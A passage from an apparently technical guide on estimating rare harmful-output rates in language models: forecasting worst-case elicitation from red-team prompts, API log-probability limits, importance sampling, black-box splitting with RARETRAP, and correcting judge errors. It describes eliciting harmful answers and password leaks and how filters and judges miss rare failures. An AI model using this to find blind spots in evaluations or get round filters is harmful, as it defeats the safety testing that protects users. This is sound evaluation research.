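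The tests used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 prompts and the aggregate risk for up to 500,000. The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
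|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the fixed sentences, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Given the average error, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 100 on average. The line forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. For safety, forecasting too high is better than forecasting too low, because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

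The errors for misaligned choices were small partly because some test prompts already had elicitation probabilities close to the maximum of 1. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5, the average error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method.

The forecasts also helped choose between two models for generating attacks, a stronger one and a cheaper one that could write more prompts on the same budget. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options' true results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

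### One fixed sentence as a stand-in for a behaviour

A model can give the same harmful information in many different words, so the probability of one fixed sentence can be far below the probability of the behaviour. The sentence's share of harmful answers can also differ between prompts, in which case multiplying by a constant may not correct the forecast. Suppose one prompt produces harmful answers 30% of the time but almost never in the chosen words, while another produces them 1% of the time but often in those exact words. The second prompt then gets the higher score, and a forecast of the extremes is based on the prompts where the sentence is most likely rather than those where harmful answers are most likely.

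The key-word probability is calculated as if the model had already written the beginning of the harmful sentence, so it can be close to 1 even for a model that almost always refuses. This measure is realistic only if attackers can write the beginning of the model's answer themselves, which some services allow.

Checking only the start of an answer can also miss a large share of hits. Schwarzer and Niekum tested whether prompts could make a model reveal a secret password, using the probability that the password was the first token of the reply. The password appeared in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies from one model, but in 170 of those it appeared only after the first token.

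Jones and colleagues' test with complete answers avoids these problems, though a key word is still an imperfect sign that an answer contains useful instructions. The test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 prompts. The average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the highest rate in the test would not rise. When the true worst-query risk rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the experiment was smaller, with deployments of at most 10,000 prompts.

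### Noisy counts and zeros

The forecast depends entirely on the highest elicitation probabilities, which is a problem when they are estimated by counting. With 100 texts per prompt, the lowest rate above zero is 1%. A prompt with no hits might have a true probability of 0.5%, but its score is minus infinity, so it can't be used to fit the line. For substances where fewer than ten prompts had any hits in 100 texts, Jones and colleagues generated 500 texts per prompt.

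Noise also pushes up the highest estimates, because the top ten prompts are partly the ones that got more hits by chance. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the evaluator generates 100 texts for each. The ten highest counts will typically be something like one 6, two 5s and seven 4s. Fitting a line through the corresponding scores gives a predicted worst-query risk of about 13% among 100,000 prompts, even though the true risk is 1% for every prompt.

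Generating new texts for the top prompts, and estimating their rates from only these texts, removes the upward bias for those prompts. To reduce computation, Jones and colleagues suggest either stopping sampling from prompts that are unlikely to be among those with the highest rates or using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling on 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, using a random 30% of the 7,725 prompts to forecast risk on the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test, since the second set is only about twice as large as the first and nearly every request has paraphrases in both.

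### Risky prompts unlike any in the test

Measuring elicitation probabilities more precisely doesn't help if the test lacks the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. Random variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, curvature in the true relationship can make it too high or too low, and a missing kind of prompt makes it too low. In their password experiment, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

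The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They chose one case to illustrate a large error, in which a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for another 2,050 prompts.

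Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same generator, which may be why their forecasts were more often too high than too low. Real users send a wider variety of prompts, and attackers adapt to the model, so even a good fit to the ten highest scores is weak evidence about a deployment a million times larger than the test.

### When all the randomness is in the input

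In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the models always choose the most probable next token, so every elicitation probability is 0 or 1. This is the opposite of sampling many answers to one prompt, because there is no within-prompt variance to reduce. The only way to improve on counting is to get more information about which inputs produce the target.

The inputs were short texts whose tokens the researchers drew independently from eight distributions, such as English words, Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For each distribution and model, they tried to estimate how often up to 256 rare target tokens would be the model's top choice. They compared four methods, two of which use importance sampling on the inputs:

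- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** estimates how much each possible input token raises the target's logit on average. It then makes helpful tokens more likely at each position, independently of the other positions.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target logit. It can find combinations of tokens that work only together.
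- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** splits the network's final activations into two uncorrelated components. It combines each input's first component with every input's second, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and computes the share that would produce the target.
- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** assumes that the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit roughly follows a normal distribution, and calculates how often the gap would close.

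QLD and GLD can give a positive estimate without finding a single input that produces the target. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why that could matter using the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking output. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. QLD's weakness is that it assumes the two components are independent. With many more samples, its accuracy stopped improving and remained below that of the importance samplers.

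To score an estimate q of a true probability P, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, P ÷ q − ln(P ÷ q) − 1. The loss depends only on the ratio P ÷ q and penalises low estimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table shows the average losses, where lower is better. The constant is the best single guess for all targets and is used in place of counting, which would almost always return zero.

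| Method | One-layer model | Two-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers did better than the other methods. MHIS did best on the two larger models, which the researchers think is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. However, even a loss of 1.48 is what an estimator would get if all its estimates were about four times too low or 11 times too high.

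The ranking also depends on a correction that would not be available in practice. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. Under that loss, the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets, and QLD was the strongest of the earlier methods. Because QLD tended to overestimate, it beat even Parulekar and Liu's method when the loss penalised underestimates heavily. It usually did not beat their method when the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally.

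Averaging the models' next-token probabilities would not solve Wu and Hilton's problem, because it estimates a different rate. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.9 after one input in a million and 0.001 after all the others, where another token is always more probable. The target's average probability is about 0.001, which is the correct rate for a model that samples at temperature 1. But a model that always chooses the most probable token produces the target on only one input in a million, so for that model the average is a thousand times too high.

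## When probabilities are unavailable, mismatched or judged wrongly

Averaging, reweighting and exact scoring all require the probabilities the software used to sample each token. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but as of late 2026, the interfaces to commercial models often return only text.

### What commercial interfaces return

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities when a model reasons before answering. Reasoning can't be turned off for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models never provide token probabilities. The other models in the family can run without reasoning, but their probabilities then come from a model that answers immediately, which may behave differently from the one most people use.

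When OpenAI's API provides probabilities, it returns them for at most 20 candidate tokens per position. If the sampled token is outside the top 20, the API reports its log-probability as −9999, a placeholder for "very unlikely".

Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probabilities worked with preview versions of Gemini 3 until requests suddenly began to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a mistake and was told that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. This exchange predates the release of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, so it doesn't settle what that model returns. Anthropic's interface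 did not offer token probabilities as of 2025.

| Models | Token probabilities | Candidates per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.X | No | None |
| Open-weight models on the evaluator's computers | Yes | Whole vocabulary |

The documented limits don't always hold. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that requesting two or more candidates caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.1 returned five without trouble. It is worth testing the interface before designing a study around it.

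### What a list of 20 candidates leaves out

A truncated list doesn't affect counting, but it leaves the stopped sum without the target's probability at every position where the target isn't among the top 20. Treating these missing values as zero makes the estimate too low, and a rare target may be missing at almost every position.

The list gives an upper limit on a missing token's probability, because that token can't be more probable than the last one listed. But these limits add up over a text. If the 20th candidate typically has a probability of 0.0002, the missing probability over 300 tokens could total up to 0.06, which is far too much uncertainty for a target with a rate of 0.001.

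Combining averaging with counting is a better solution. At positions where the target is on the list, the evaluator adds its probability. At other positions, the evaluator adds 1 if the software draws the target and 0 if it doesn't. The prefix determines whether the target is on the list, so each position still contributes the target's probability on average, and the estimate is unbiased.

For example, suppose 1% of texts contain a position where the target is on the list with a probability of 0.2. At 300 other positions in every text, the target has a probability of 0.00001 and is not on the list. The listed positions add 0.002 to the expected number of occurrences per text and the unlisted ones add 0.003, so ignoring the missing values would give 0.002 instead of 0.005. The combined method gives the right answer on average, with about a third less variance than counting. The same correction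 works for potentials, where the evaluator averages over the listed tokens and uses the actual increment whenever the software draws an unlisted one.

The avoidance product is also harder to compute through OpenAI's interface. One setting lowers a chosen token's score before sampling, and the maximum reduction should ban the token. But the method also needs the token's probability without the ban, which could require a second request at every position.

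Importance sampling suffers most, because calculating a weight requires the probability of every token in the text. If 1% of tokens fall outside the top 20, only about 5% of 300-token texts have a complete set of probabilities. Using the −9999 placeholder for the original model gives the other texts a weight of practically zero. The interface also reports probabilities only for tokens that its own model has just generated, so an evaluator can't submit a text written by another model to get its probability. This rules out most proposals, and steering would also require access to activations. Looking ahead for a phrase and scoring a memorised passage fail for the same reason, because both require probabilities for text the model hasn't just generated.

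### Probabilities from before the sampling settings

Even a complete list of probabilities is misleading if the software samples from different ones. Suppose the network gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the target 0.01, and the software then samples at a temperature of 0.5. This squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the target's true chance is about 0.0001. If the interface reports the original values, averaging them gives a rate nearly 100 times too high. With top-p at 0.98, the software would keep only the first token and could never produce the target.

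OpenAI defines the reported values without mentioning temperature or top-p, so it is unclear whether they reflect these settings. An evaluator can avoid this problem by setting both to 1, if the interface allows it. Otherwise, the evaluator can apply the settings to the reported values, but an exact calculation requires the whole distribution. The 20 most likely tokens are usually enough at low temperatures, which concentrate the probability on the top tokens, but are less reliable at high temperatures.

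Some interfaces also ignore sampling settings. According to a blog post by Vincent Schmalbach on Google's migration guide, requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash can still specify temperature, top-p and top-k, but the values have no effect. An evaluator who compared hit rates at two temperatures would then be comparing two samples from the same distribution.

Comparing stopped sums with counts can reveal many mismatches, because the stopped sum for any token should equal, on average, the share of texts that contain it. If the sums for a fairly common word average 0.30 but the word appears in 41% of 1,000 texts, chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 41% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Agreement on common words is weaker evidence about rare ones, because top-p sampling can remove a rare token while barely changing the probabilities of the rest.

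### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens that the provider doesn't show. If the interface did report probabilities for the visible answer, averaging them over many runs would still be valid, as it is for any answer that follows sampled reasoning. But an importance weight would be wrong without the hidden tokens' probabilities, because those tokens are part of the generated text.

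### How small errors multiply

Two computers can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same model and text. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. Hosted copies of an open-weight model may also store the weights with fewer digits than the copy an evaluator uses for scoring.

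In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, generated 1,000 answers to one prompt with a Qwen3 model at temperature 0, where every answer should be the same, and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and eight another. When they changed the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order in which the model's numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. Commercial providers don't promise identical answers. OpenAI never guaranteed them from its seed setting, which is now deprecated, and Google's *GenerationConfig* describes seeded output as only mostly deterministic.

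Rounding differences matter little for counting at ordinary temperatures, because changing a token's chance from 0.500 to 0.501 hardly affects how often anything happens. They matter little for the stopped sum as well. If every reported probability is 1% too high, so is the sum. An importance weight, however, is a product, so the errors multiply:

| Error in each token's ratio | Typical error after 100 tokens | After 300 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
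|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% too high | 2.7 times | 20 times | 21,000 times |
| Random, about 1% in either direction | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Random, about 5% in either direction | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 4.9 times |

Random errors partly cancel, so they grow much more slowly than consistent ones. They can still bias the average upward, because overestimating a weight by a factor of 2.4 adds more to the average than underestimating it by the same factor removes. With independent errors of about 5% per token, the average weight after 300 tokens is about 45% too high.

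The evaluator can limit the error by computing both models' probabilities with the same software and settings, and by using the altered model only for the first few tokens. If the evaluator sets the ratios after the tenth token to exactly 1, a consistent 1% error in each earlier ratio adds up to only about 10%.

### Filters outside the model

Many providers run separate programs that check answers and can block them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, classifiers look for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while GPT-5.6 is still writing, and they sometimes stop legitimate work. The model's token probabilities don't account for these filters.

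If a model writes harmful answers at a rate of 0.001 and a filter blocks 95% of them, users see them at a rate of 0.00005. Averaging the model's probabilities would estimate the first rate, which is useful for studying the model's own behaviour. Counting the harmful answers that get past the filter would estimate the second, which is useful for assessing the risk to users while the filter works.

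Blocked answers should stay in the total as a separate category. Suppose 730 of 1,000 requests are blocked and 27 of the others produce a hit. The service's hit rate is 2.7%, but leaving out the blocked requests would give 10%.

### Estimating tails from text alone

Splitting can reach rare events without token probabilities if the evaluator varies the prompt instead of the model's sampled outputs. The September 2026 study *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* does this with RARETRAP. The target model only has to accept a prompt and return an answer.

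The method first needs a distribution of prompts that it can sample from and change gradually. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points, one for each position in the prompt. The points lie in the token embedding space of a small open model, called the surrogate, and the method replaces each point with the nearest token. The resulting prompt usually makes little sense, and a small change in the random numbers changes only some of its tokens.

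The researchers measured two kinds of wasteful behaviour: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat themselves almost completely. Their repetition score is 1 minus the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences, and an answer counted as a hit if it scored at least 0.99.

RARETRAP first sends 200 random prompts. If at least 20 produce a hit, it reports the share of prompts that did and stops. Otherwise, it extends the sample to 1,000 prompts and applies multilevel splitting, setting each threshold at the severity that the top 10% of answers reach. Each further level uses 900 new prompts, made by slightly changing the random numbers used to generate the 100 prompts with the most severe answers.

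For Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the first threshold was 637 tokens and the second was 1,267. 93% of the sample above the second threshold reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093. This took 2,800 prompts. Counting with the same number of prompts would have found about 26 hits, for a relative standard error of about 20%. Splitting would have an error of about 13% if the samples at each level were independent, but the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from, so its real advantage over counting is smaller.

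The advantage is clearer for rarer events. Using 3,700 prompts, the researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers at medium reasoning effort reached 6,000 tokens at a rate of 0.00023. Counting over the same number of prompts would have had only about a 58% chance of finding even one such answer. GPT-5.4, at a higher reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens at an estimated rate of 0.013. In nearly all of those cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit and the user would have seen no text.

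In four tests where the researchers also used counting, the average of five runs fell within the count's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates these tests covered.

### A rate over artificial prompts

RARETRAP estimates something very different from how often one prompt produces an output. For the open-weight models, the researchers always chose the most probable token, so all the randomness was in the prompts, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments. A prompt that leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 random samples would therefore normally count as harmless. The researchers used default random sampling for the two commercial models, so those rates are averages over both prompts and answers.

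The rates also depend heavily on the surrogate. For Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the rate of very long answers was 0.0093 with a small Qwen model as the surrogate but 0.545 with Nemotron itself, a 59-fold difference. Both figures can be right because each surrogate produces different prompts. Models can be compared fairly on prompts from the same surrogate. On the small Qwen model's prompts, the open-weight models' rates ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning. But the researchers warn against treating any of these figures as real-world rates. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which shows how unusual they were.

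Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually. Answer length works well because almost every answer has a different length. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful answers gives only five scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If 99.9% of answers score 0, the top 10% can't be separated from the rest, so the method has nothing to guide its search. RARETRAP notes that ties can also bias its estimates.

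### Judge errors at low rates

All these methods estimate how often the judge considers an answer a hit. This differs from the true rate if the judge makes mistakes. Let the sensitivity, s, be the share of true hits that the judge recognises, and let the false-positive rate, f, be the share of other texts that it wrongly calls hits. If the true rate is P, the measured rate is

M = s × P + f × (1 − P)

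A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% is excellent for common events but overestimates the rate of rare ones. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the measured rate is 0.00009 from true positives plus 0.0009999 from false positives, or about 0.00109, which is about 11 times the true rate.

| True rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ true | Share of reported hits that are real |
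|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0909 | 0.91 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.00999 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.0019 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00109 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 101 | 0.9% |

When the true rate is below about 0.001, the measured rate mostly reflects the judge's false alarms, so real differences between models are hard to see. If two models have true rates of 0.0001 and 0.0005, their measured rates are 0.00109 and 0.00145, and a fivefold difference looks like a 33% difference.

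Drawing more samples doesn't correct the judge's errors. After ten million texts, the 95% interval would run from about 0.00107 to 0.00111, but it would be an interval for the rate at which the judge flags texts, not the true rate. A potential that predicts the judge's verdict would reach the same figure with fewer texts. Importance sampling also estimates the judge's rate, but its errors can be harder to notice. If the false alarms come mostly from ordinary refusals, a proposal that rarely refuses will seldom generate them, and the few it does generate will have large weights. Some runs will then give estimates close to the true rate, and others will give estimates that are far too high.

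### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

P = (M − f) ÷ (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.0001, which matches the true rate. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one has a large effect. If the evaluator believes the false-positive rate is 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the corrected rate doubles to 0.0002. If the evaluator believes it is 0.0011, the corrected rate is slightly negative.

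Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough can take millions of labels. Suppose people check 10,000 texts that are not hits and find that the judge wrongly marked ten of them as hits. The estimated false-positive rate then has a standard error of about 0.0003, three times the true hit rate. Reducing the error this adds to the final estimate to 10% of the true hit rate would take about 12 million labelled texts. If people can label texts without mistakes, it would be easier to have them look for hits directly, without the judge, because the same precision would take only about a million texts.

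### Reviewing the reported hits

Checking only the texts that the judge reports as hits takes far less work. Among a million texts, the judge would report about 1,090 hits, of which 90 are real. Removing the other 1,000 gives a rate of 0.00009, which is only 10% too low. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 corrects for the real hits it missed. An error of a few percentage points in the sensitivity changes the result by only a few per cent.

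If reviewing all 1,090 texts takes too long, the evaluator can check a random sample and multiply the judge's rate by the share of the sample that are real hits. A sample of 200 would contain about 17 real hits, which gives a relative standard error of about 24%, compared with about 11% for checking every text. The reviewers must be accurate, because wrongly confirming even 1% of the false alarms would add ten false hits to the 90 real ones.

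The judge's sensitivity is harder to measure for rare events, because the evaluator needs known hits. Hits written by people for the test or produced by an altered model may be easier to recognise than those the original model produces. A judge that recognises 90% of obvious harmful answers may recognise only 30% of subtle ones, and checking the hits it reported can't reveal the hits it missed. The reviewed rate is then best treated as a lower bound.
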